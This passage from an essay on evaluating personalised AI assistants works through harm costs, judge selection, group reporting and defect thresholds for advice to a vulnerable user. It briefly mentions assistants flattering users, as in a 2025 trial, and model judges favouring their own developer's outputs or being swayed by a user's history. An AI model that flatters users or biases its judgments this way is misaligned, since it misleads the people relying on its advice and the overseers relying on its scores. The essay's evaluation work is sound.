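| Medication | None | 98 of 100 | $20 |
| Medication | Another user's | 97 of 100 | $30 |
| Sleep | B's | 10 of 100 | $90 |
| Sleep | None | 10 of 100 | $90 |
| Sleep | Another user's | 10 of 100 | $90 |

On questions about medication, B's history lowers the number of acceptable answers by 28. Another user's history lowers it by only one, which could easily be chance, so almost all of the drop comes from something particular to B. Suppose that under a policy where B's liking for encouragement affects only the wording, the panel accepts 96 answers and the expected harm falls to $40. Even if B values the lost encouragement at $5 per answer, this policy is better by $255.

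The assistant gives everyone the same sleep tips about coffee and naps, whatever their history. For B, 90 of the 100 answers are unacceptable because the assistant had a record of the crisis and didn't use it. An evaluator who looked only at differences between users' answers would miss this. If a policy of checking for relevant health facts reduced the unacceptable answers to 20, at a cost to B of $3 in unwanted warnings, it would be better by $67 per answer, so the original policy is at fault for failing to adapt. A panel judging the same tips for user A might accept nearly all of them.

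Failures like this may be common. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, found possible problems in one answer in ten, often because the model had not taken the user's situation into account.

The evaluator should also consider how often people ask each question. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how common that type is in real use. If B asks about medication once a year and about sleep four times, the yearly harm is $300 from the medication question and $360 from the sleep question, even though each answer about medication looks much worse. The frequencies have to come from people like B, because the average user may rarely ask either question.

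### Who should judge

Users' ratings are useful evidence that an answer helped, but poor evidence that it was safe. B can judge better than anyone whether an answer was kind, clear and practical, but may not know that it was dangerous. B may also prefer flattery, as the users in OpenAI's trial of April 2025 seemed to.

A panel from B's group is less likely to enjoy flattery meant for B, and its members know what a crisis is like. They may still know little about drugs, and some may have learned to expect poor advice. Showing them B's real history would also expose B's secrets to strangers, although an invented history or a short summary would reduce this problem.

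Experts can recognise dangers that a panel would miss, but they are expensive and may disagree. Kempermann and colleagues asked ten professionals per subject to rank the facts about a client that matter most for safe advice. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the professionals' agreement was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits. The verdict on B could therefore depend heavily on which expert the evaluator asked.

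Detailed criteria can help experts catch serious errors in answers that sound careful. In WHBench, models recognised urgent situations in at least 88.7% of cases, but their awareness of *contraindications* (reasons a treatment is unsafe for a particular patient) ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%. An expert who gave only an overall impression might notice the urgent tone and miss the unsafe treatment.

A model can score thousands of answers cheaply, but it has biases of its own. It may favour answers from its own developer's models, which is why Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose a judge from another company. B's history could also mislead the judge, because memories that make a harmful request look legitimate to an assistant may do the same to a judge. The judge might also give an encouraging answer a higher score because the history records that B likes encouragement.

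The judge may also have the opposite bias and mark down every answer to a vulnerable user. An evaluator can test for this by telling the judge that the user has an unrelated vulnerability, such as a severe nut allergy when the question is about savings accounts. If the score falls, the judge is reacting to the label rather than to a danger. Removing the rule about taking off a point would also help, because the likelihood and severity of harm should already reflect the user's situation.

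Scoring works best when experts write the criteria for danger, a panel sets the minimum that people like B can count on, and users rate how helpful the answers are. A model can then apply the criteria to the full set of answers, while experts check a random sample that includes answers the model labelled safe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's check shows why the sample needs those answers. One of them read 128 conversations that the judge had labelled high-risk and found a concrete problem in every one, but this could not show how many dangerous conversations the judge had missed.

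### Reporting by group

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, 20 of whom are vulnerable. Under one policy, the vulnerable users' answers score 2 out of 7 and everyone else's score 6, so the average is 5.92. Under a second policy, every answer scores 5.8. The first policy has the higher average even though it gives the vulnerable users dangerous advice, so a report should also state the worst-off group's score.

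Taking these averages also treats the step from 2 to 3 as worth as much as the step from 5 to 6. Yu and colleagues point out that benchmark designers rarely justify this assumption. The share of users who receive answers scoring below a stated level is easier to interpret.

Evaluators cannot report on every possible group. *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of safety for students, uses 14 student attributes. Even if each had only two values, there would be 16,384 combinations. The report should therefore also show how widely scores vary between individual users. If most people in B's group score 6 but a few score 1, something other than the crisis is probably putting those few at risk, and the evaluator can look for it.

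Judging answers without the user's background can hide differences between groups. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, age had little connection with risk until the judge saw the profiles. After adjusting for the type of question and the original score, conversations with users aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to become high-risk as those with users aged 18 to 25. The researchers think this is because older users revealed more illnesses and medicines, not because ChatGPT treated them differently.

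The researchers also graded each user by their worst health conversation. Without profiles, about one conversation in five was high-risk, but between 51.6% and 61.7% of users had at least one. This measure is useful because a single bad answer can do serious harm, but it rises as people use the assistant more, even if its answers get no worse. If each conversation independently had a 1 in 5 chance of being high-risk, someone with five conversations would have a 67% chance of at least one. A report should give the share of conversations that were high-risk, the share of users who had at least one, and the number of conversations per user.

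### From a score to a finding of defect

Evaluators have to choose which scores count as defects, and the choice can be arbitrary. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted scores of 3 or less as high-risk, which they describe as their own convention. By that measure, between 20.6% and 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. If they had counted only scores of 1 and 2, the figures would have been between 14.2% and 19.6%. Evaluators should choose the threshold before they see the results, and should publish the full distribution of scores so that others can try a different threshold.

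For a personalised assistant, the evaluator could apply the ceiling of 1 in 2,000 to any group's yearly risk and compare policies that fall below it with a feasible alternative. In the invented example, the chance that a medication answer harms someone like B is 30/100 × 1/50, or about 1 in 167. If people like B ask once a year, their risk is far above the ceiling. The alternative policy reduces the chance to 4/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,250. The original policy is therefore defective by both standards, but the alternative still exceeds the ceiling, so the developer would have to improve it further.

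A test also needs enough cases to support its verdict. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a version of an assistant that adapted to the user's state failed a basic safety requirement in 6 of 72 cases, while the ordinary version failed in 1 of 72. The difference was not statistically significant. If the maximum acceptable failure rate were 5%, neither version would clearly pass or fail, because the adaptive version's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 17%, and the ordinary version's from almost zero to about 7.5%.

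The evaluator therefore needs three possible verdicts. The system is defective if the whole plausible range is above the ceiling, acceptable on this measure if the whole range is below it, and undecided otherwise. A regulator could block the release of an undecided system, which would give the developer a reason to pay for a larger test.
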